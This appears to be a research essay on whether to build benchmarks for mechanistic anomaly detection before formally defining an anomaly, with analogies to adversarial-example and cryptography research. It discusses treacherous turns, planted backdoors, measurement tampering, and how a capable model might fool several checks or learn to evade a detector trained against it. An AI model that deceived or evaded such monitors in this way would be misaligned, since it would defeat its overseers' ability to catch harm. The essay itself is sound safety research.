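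Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within the usual limit of 0.3 on changes to the image. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the defence failed every time. They also drew lines across the digits at random angles, which typically caused an error after about six attempts.

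The definition didn't make measurement reliable even within the game, because finding the attacker's best move is computationally intractable in general. Researchers had to estimate a defence's strength by trying particular attacks, and later studies found that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their developers had reported.

The problem was partly how people used the definition. The researchers who introduced it as a measure of success intended a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped its solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the score directly and didn't seem to carry over. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the toy problem and co-wrote the critique, still thought research on small changes could be useful basic science.

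Safe distillation and the formal backdoor game could have the same effect on anomaly detection. They are precise enough to attract many comparable papers, but they omit much of what makes a treacherous turn worrying. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because nobody has a confirmed treacherous turn to compare with a definition of a mechanistic anomaly. Gilmer and colleagues could at least compare the fixed distance with what real spammers and video pirates do.

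### Security definitions in cryptography

Cryptographers often support a new scheme with a proof that it meets a formal definition of security. Here too, practice sometimes came before definition. RSA, which can produce digital signatures, dates from the 1970s, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest proposed the standard definition of a secure signature scheme in 1984. In their definition, an attacker may request signatures on any messages it chooses, and wins if it then forges a valid signature on a new message. A security proof shows that any attacker that wins would also violate a stated assumption, such as that factoring very large numbers is hard.

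Koblitz and Menezes, two of the best-known critics of these proofs, acknowledge in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that the proofs have benefits. Proofs make designers be precise, and they rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on others. But Koblitz and Menezes also describe many definitions that left out something real attackers could do.

The 1984 definition, for example, covers only forgery. Suppose Alice signs her number in an online lottery and wins. With some signature schemes that meet the definition, Bob can claim her prize without forging a signature, by creating his own key under which hers also appears valid. Nobody had foreseen online lotteries in 1984. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack of this kind on a draft procedure for issuing website certificates. It would have let an attacker impersonate any website, but the designers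 fixed the procedure before anyone used it.

Other proofs described a slightly different system from the one people used. When two Bluetooth devices connect, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with two coordinates. The owner then checks that both devices show the same six-digit code. A proof published in 2009 assumed that the code depended on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended only on the first. In 2018, two researchers showed that an intruder could replace the second coordinates with zero without changing the code. A quarter of the time, both devices would then agree on a key of 0, which the intruder also knew.

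Attacks on the encryption that protects web traffic have repeatedly exploited details that security proofs left out or ruled out by assumption. A 2001 proof left out the filler that real systems add to messages, and in 2003 attackers recovered parts of messages by observing how systems rejected incorrect filler. Designers revised the protocol, and in 2011 other researchers proved a version of it secure on the assumption that all rejections look alike to an attacker. In 2013 an attack exploited small differences in how long the rejections took.

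The definitions were still useful despite these failures. Because each proof stated its assumptions about the attacker and the system, critics could identify exactly where reality differed, and designers knew what to repair. Designers rarely get such specific guidance from a low benchmark score. But Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to look for a formal model of every attack that uses physical clues such as timing or power consumption, and they recommend practical countermeasures instead.

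Cryptography resembles the treacherous turn more than thermometry does, because it deals with intelligent opponents. In mechanistic anomaly detection, though, the opponent may be the model itself. Cryptographers also design their own schemes and can choose ones that are easier to analyse, but nobody designs the internal mechanisms of a trained network this way.

### When each order worked

Scientists could successfully measure temperature before defining it because they could check a thermometer against many independent regularities, including the freezing and boiling of water, thermometers of the same and different types, and eventually the physics of energy. An error missed in one comparison was likely to show up in another. Wu and Keogh had the same kind of independent check in the electrocardiogram. When benchmarks had only a set of labels, errors could persist through dozens of papers.

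This condition holds in part for planted anomalies. Builders know whether the trigger is in the input, and they can test separately whether the model learned the planted behaviour. They can also compare detectors that use different evidence, such as activations and responses to small weight changes, and run a detector on a model that never learned the behaviour. The condition mostly fails for a treacherous turn, because nobody has a confirmed example to check a detector against, and a capable model might learn to make several of the checks give the same false result.

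Defining first worked best when people could state the threat completely: what the attacker wants, what it can observe and what it can do. The definition of signature forgery comes close to this, though even it didn't cover the attack on the lottery. For adversarial examples, a precise definition wasn't enough, because it only allowed changes within a fixed distance of the original input, which excluded most of what real attackers would try.

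Mechanistic anomalies in general don't meet this condition. Nobody can say exactly when two mechanisms are the same, or list all the ways a model could exploit a new one. Safe distillation and the backdoor game meet it within their own rules, but both leave out important anomalies.

These four histories offer only an analogy. They are a small, selective sample, and we can't know whether thermometry would have advanced faster if the definition had come first. Thermometry also had time to correct its instruments. About 150 years passed between Halley's complaint and Regnault's experiments, and a bad thermometer was mostly a nuisance during that time, whereas developers who rely on a bad anomaly detector may not get a chance to correct it.

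## The arguments for waiting and for building first

Nobody discussed so far takes the strict definition-first position, so the argument for waiting is a reconstruction, based partly on remarks by people who reject its conclusion. Building first has open defenders, but they haven't set out their argument step by step either. Numbering the premises of each argument makes its weak points easier to see.

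### The case for waiting

Put briefly, a benchmark built today will reward detectors for the wrong thing, and a definition worth waiting for would prevent this.

1. A benchmark score needs a criterion for "anomalous mechanism".

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to making this point. It argues that anomaly detection mainly requires better ways of splitting a network into parts, because researchers have to be confident about what counts as an individual mechanism. Sparse dictionary learning, a common method, breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method identifies the active features but not the active mechanisms, which are in the weights.

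That argument is about building detectors, and a benchmark may need less. In the measurement tampering benchmark by Roger and colleagues, the label for a vault program records whether the diamond survived, which can be checked without counting mechanisms. Such outcome labels are enough for tampering whenever the builder can see the outcome. They are less suitable for measuring how well a detector recognises mechanisms, because a model might do harm by the same mechanism it uses for honest work, and a detector that correctly classed that mechanism as normal would lose marks. So the premise holds for benchmarks of mechanism detection but not for benchmarks of harm detection, which would satisfy many developers.

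2. Without a definition, the criterion is the builder's construction or intuition.

Jenner and colleagues concede this about their own field, and Keenan and colleagues define what is normal through their choice of trusted set. The premise is true, but it would also apply to a formal definition, because researchers would judge the definition by their intuitions about clear cases. If a proposed formula classified doctored cameras as normal, researchers would reject the formula rather than change their minds about the cameras.

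A definition would mainly help with unclear cases. One of the toy problems in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post has a program that draws pictures from a list of instructions and a network that reports whether there is a square near the centre. Usually the network reports a square because an instruction placed one there. Occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. These reasons are clearly different. But suppose another shape covers one side of a real square and a stray line happens to replace that side. Without a definition, a benchmark builder would have to drop this picture or label it arbitrarily. With a finished definition, the builder could work out how much of the network's answer came from the usual reason.

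3. Researchers who choose detectors by such scores will end up with detectors that exploit the construction.

Jenner and colleagues see a significant risk of this. Christiano's toy problems show how it could happen. He expected that simply training a classifier would solve these miniature versions of the vault, but that solving them by detecting mechanisms would be hard. A high score on them would therefore not show that a detector worked as its designer intended.

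The best objection is that people have found and repaired such flaws without a definition. The builders of the quirky-model benchmark noticed that a detector could succeed by recognising the name "Alice", so they replaced the names. But people can repair only the flaws they think of. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano suggested making the defender commit to a detector before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. This safeguard doesn't depend on spotting each flaw, because the defender can't tune the detector to one particular construction. He thought that if a defender reliably won this game, it would be meaningful evidence that people can tell a model's mechanisms apart. However, the detector could still exploit something that all backdoors share, such as having been trained into the model.

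4. A definition would supply the right criterion.

This is a reconstruction of what ARC hopes for, and clever defences and patient schemers already give reason to doubt it. Mark Xu told Filan that someone might formalise heuristic arguments and then find that they couldn't do any of the things ARC wanted them for, though he thought this unlikely. He thought the hardest part was formalising them in a way that lets people find them, since a proof is already a formal explanation and nobody can find one for a large network.

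Xu also doubted that there would be separate mechanisms to count. He expected a layered mess in which one thing splits into two and then interacts with a third, so that nobody could list seven distinct reasons for what a program does. If he is right, a definition would give each case a degree of abnormality. AUROC requires each case to be either normal or anomalous, so a benchmark builder would still have to choose a cut-off by judgement.

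A clear advantage of even a partial definition is that researchers can tell when they have failed. In a comment under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that explaining the tiny AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone, and that ARC's sense of "explain" is precise enough to make it obvious that the work isn't done. Benchmark builders have no comparable way to tell when a benchmark is good enough. ARC, however, still lacks a similarly precise method for attributing a single output to parts of an explanation.

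5. The definition will come soon enough.

This is the least secure premise, and nobody quoted here asserts it. In July 2023 Xu told Filan there was a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as ARC expected within about five years. He had been giving that estimate for some months and thought perhaps four and a half years were left, which would put the deadline around the start of 2028. Christiano's current estimate is about 10 percent, for goals that don't even include the definition.

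A 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center gives some reason for optimism. It describes the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress its author had seen there since 2022. But that progress brings a definition of an anomaly closer only if someone resumes work on one.

A defender of waiting could give up this last premise and argue that a premature benchmark is worse than none, so it is right to wait however long the definition takes. That argument depends almost entirely on the claim that detectors will exploit how the benchmark was built and that nobody will notice. The repair of the quirky-model benchmark is evidence against so strong a claim.

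### The case for building first

The argument for building benchmarks first is that clear examples are already available, working on them would help produce a definition, and any mistakes along the way would be tolerable.

1. People can recognise some clear cases before they have a definition.

Christiano relied on this in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post. He found it hard to work on algorithms for finding explanations without a precise idea of what an explanation is. But he thought researchers could still make progress on cases where the explanation is intuitively clear and only the search for it is hard. He also thought that any detection strategy should catch backdoors, that it is easy to tell whether a strategy catches them, and that researchers can plant backdoors even in very small models.

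Clear cases may well be unrepresentative, because builders choose them for their clarity. This makes a pass less informative than a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of the detectors that would work on a real treacherous turn pass a backdoor test, as do 60 percent of those that wouldn't. Someone who gives a detector an even chance of working should raise that to about 61 percent if it passes and lower it to about 11 percent if it fails. Such a test is still useful as a filter, even though passing it is weak evidence that a detector works.

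2. Failures on clear cases show which distinctions a definition has to draw.

Nobody states this premise exactly this way, but ARC's discarded ideas support it. Filan asked Xu why ARC didn't use the principle of maximum entropy, which means being as uncertain as the known facts allow. Xu answered with a circuit of two wires, each on half the time. Suppose we add a third wire that is on only when both of the others are, and that feeds into nothing. It should be on a quarter of the time. But maximizing uncertainty about the new wire as well pulls its probability up towards one half, which requires making the first two wires slightly correlated and more likely to be on (about 60 percent, in Xu's rough figures). It seems plainly wrong for a useless wire at the end of the circuit to change the estimates for wires at the beginning.

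Xu's second reason came from the intended use. The two-sensor rule for telling tampering from an honest defence requires a detector to accept that each sensor shows a diamond while dropping the conclusion that both do. No consistent probability distribution allows that, so the intended use ruled out a definition built on such distributions before anyone had finished it.

But these were cases on paper with a handful of variables, and it is hard to find a benchmark score that has served the same purpose. Xu said that ARC's staff often write code to check the accuracy of their estimators or to search at random for counterexamples, but he didn't consider this experimental work. After Hilton's team found that the best black-box methods beat its white-box ones on small language models, it moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. It isn't clear whether the result prompted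 the move.

Christiano himself now doubts that failure will teach us much, at least for alignment methods in general. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that people could hope for inspiration from how current methods break down, but that he "wouldn't bet on it". The premise that we can learn from failure therefore has good support for small problems with known answers, but much less for benchmarks on large language models.

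3. A formal method will need test cases and baselines when it arrives.

Jenner and colleagues make this argument directly, and add that a benchmark would be useful to other researchers in the meantime. For example, it is hard to judge whether a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for sparse dictionary learning, has found meaningful features, because "meaningful" usually depends on human understanding. Researchers could much more easily check whether simple anomaly detectors do better with those features than with the raw activations. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that this test wouldn't measure everything people want from interpretability.

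Baselines matter because a sophisticated method can look successful until it is compared with a simple one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, EleutherAI reported that none of the mechanistic methods it tried consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations. Without that comparison, researchers might have taken a mechanistic detector's high AUROC as evidence that mechanisms were the right thing to measure.

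A benchmark built early might not suit the formal method, though, if that method at first works only on very small networks or needs a record of training. This looks more like a reason to build some small benchmarks with saved training checkpoints, which would take few resources, than to build none.

4. A poor benchmark does limited harm.

This premise is also a reconstruction, but the argument fails without it. The other three premises show only that benchmarks would be somewhat useful, and a small benefit wouldn't justify a serious risk.

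One risk is that a field settles on the wrong target, as happened with the fixed distance in research on adversarial examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection is still small enough to change direction easily. Jenner and colleagues hope that clear early results will attract machine learning researchers, including some whose interest is unrelated to catastrophic risk. If that happens, the field may become harder to redirect. The newcomers would bring methods and talent, but they would have less reason to abandon a benchmark that stopped tracking the safety problem. The field would be wise to correct its benchmarks before it grows.

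The other risk is that someone treats a good score as an assurance of safety. How serious this is depends on what people use the score for.

### Comparing methods and justifying deployment

Suppose a benchmark overstates every detector's AUROC by 0.10, so two detectors that would score 0.80 and 0.70 on realistic cases score 0.90 and 0.80. A researcher can still use the benchmark to pick the better one. But a developer who considers 0.90 good enough to deploy a model would be wrong to rely on the first detector, which would score only 0.80 on realistic cases.

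Many flaws help some detectors more than others. If the weaker detector can exploit the names in the prompts and gains 0.25 instead of 0.10, it scores 0.95 and beats the stronger one, so the researcher is misled too. The researcher's mistake may waste a few months of work, and a second benchmark with different names would probably expose it. But the developer might discover the mistake only when the model does something irreversible.

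A decision to deploy also requires things that a ranking can't provide, such as an alarm threshold and reason to think that real anomalies will resemble the planted ones. Even catching every planted anomaly would not show that real ones resemble them.

The arguments for waiting are therefore much stronger when people use a benchmark to justify deployment. If the score is supposed to hold for a catastrophe the builder never imagined, it matters a great deal that the builder invented the criterion. A formal definition might help close that gap, because someone could try to show that the planted anomaly and the feared one depart from the normal reasons in the same way. It wouldn't be enough, since the developer would still need a clean trusted set and a judgement about which departures are harmful. This is an argument against relying on the score, not against building the benchmark.

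Some uses fall in between. A developer who will deploy a model anyway might add a detector that nobody has properly validated, which seems reasonable as long as they don't use it as an excuse to relax other safeguards. Training a model against a detector is riskier. Jenner and colleagues list as an open question whether such a model would stop tampering with measurements or just learn to evade the detector. The training also changes the model, so the detector's earlier benchmark score may no longer hold.

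These uses are hard to keep separate in practice because the same score is used for all of them. Benchmark builders can make misuse less likely by publishing each score alongside those of simple baselines and of a control model that never learned the planted behaviour, and by not setting a pass mark. A pass mark doesn't help compare detectors, and it encourages people to treat the benchmark as permission to use a detector that passes.

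### What working on both commits researchers to

Most of these researchers favour doing both kinds of work at once. Jenner and colleagues want a broad empirical programme alongside ARC's theory. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano expected that going back and forth between formalising explanations and thinking carefully about how to use them would be productive. This position is attractive partly because it is easy to hold, but two groups working side by side are running separate projects unless one group's results sometimes change the other's plans.

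Theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have said what would make them change course. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. Mike Winer says in his account for ARC that continued failure to find good toy examples of structure in simple models would be "a huge red flag". These commitments are useful, but neither is about anomaly benchmarks. On the empirical side, Jenner and colleagues don't say what theoretical result would lead them to drop or relabel a benchmark.

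ARC might also continue its research without ever producing what the benchmark builders need. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC would probably stay interested in explanations even if anomaly detection proved unworkable, so progress on explanations does not always bring the definition closer.

If the two sides are meant to correct each other, they should agree beforehand on how they would respond to results like these. The responses are suggestions that seem to follow from the position, and none of its defenders has adopted them:

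| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Simple detectors match explanation-based ones on every test | Theorists name a task on which they expect to win, and builders create it |
| Detectors raise alarms at slightly unfamiliar, harmless cases | Theorists treat false alarms as a central problem, and builders score them separately |
| A formal rule works on tiny networks | Builders calculate labels for those networks and compare them with the planted labels |
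| Calculated and planted labels disagree on clear cases | Both groups re-examine the cases before trusting either set of labels |
| Attempts to explain toy networks keep failing | Builders stop planning for a definition and put more effort into outcome labels and controls |

The comparison with simple detectors would test Xu's claim that methods such as retraining probably wouldn't work in harder settings. If theorists can describe such a setting in enough detail to build it, the next benchmark could show whether he was right. If they can't, his claim isn't a reason for others to discount the simple methods.

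Agreeing on responses is easy, but staffing both projects is harder. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that ARC's approach has the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full-time. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues said that very few people were working on the empirical side, many of them part-time, and that they were getting through only a fraction of the obvious experiments.

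The two projects mostly need different people, so the choice between them is less stark than it looks from the numbers. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, says that work on estimators is easy to divide among academics, each of whom could take a type of system they already know. Empirical work on anomalies is much like ordinary machine learning research and overlaps with established fields such as backdoor detection. A mathematician who joins the theoretical work usually wouldn't have worked on benchmarks otherwise. The two projects compete mainly for funding and for the few people who understand both well enough to connect them.

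Where there is a real choice, timing is a reason to do some theory now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He expects people would then have months or years to find alternatives, with most of their attention on immediate threats. Slow conceptual work is hard to start under those conditions. AI might speed it up, and ARC is hiring someone to automate its own research, but Christiano doesn't expect automation to make preparation unnecessary.

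His own account also suggests that theory should get the smaller share of the work. He presents ARC as a backup plan, and says one of the main arguments against such projects is that developers could push existing methods much further than they do. He also thinks scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to fundamentally new methods. Experiments on what detectors respond to seem to count as scientific understanding, though he wasn't discussing anomaly benchmarks.

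Someone who understands both sides may contribute most by building a very small benchmark. They could plant a backdoor in a network with a few dozen parameters, work out an explanation of its normal behaviour, and test the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) detection rule alongside a simple detector that reads activations. In 2022, ARC was working on a version of this problem for models whose variation can be predicted accurately by covariance propagation. If the rule separated backdoored cases from normal ones, builders would have their first labels calculated from a definition, though only for a toy model. If nobody could make the rule work at that size, it would be hard to justify waiting for it to work on a language model.
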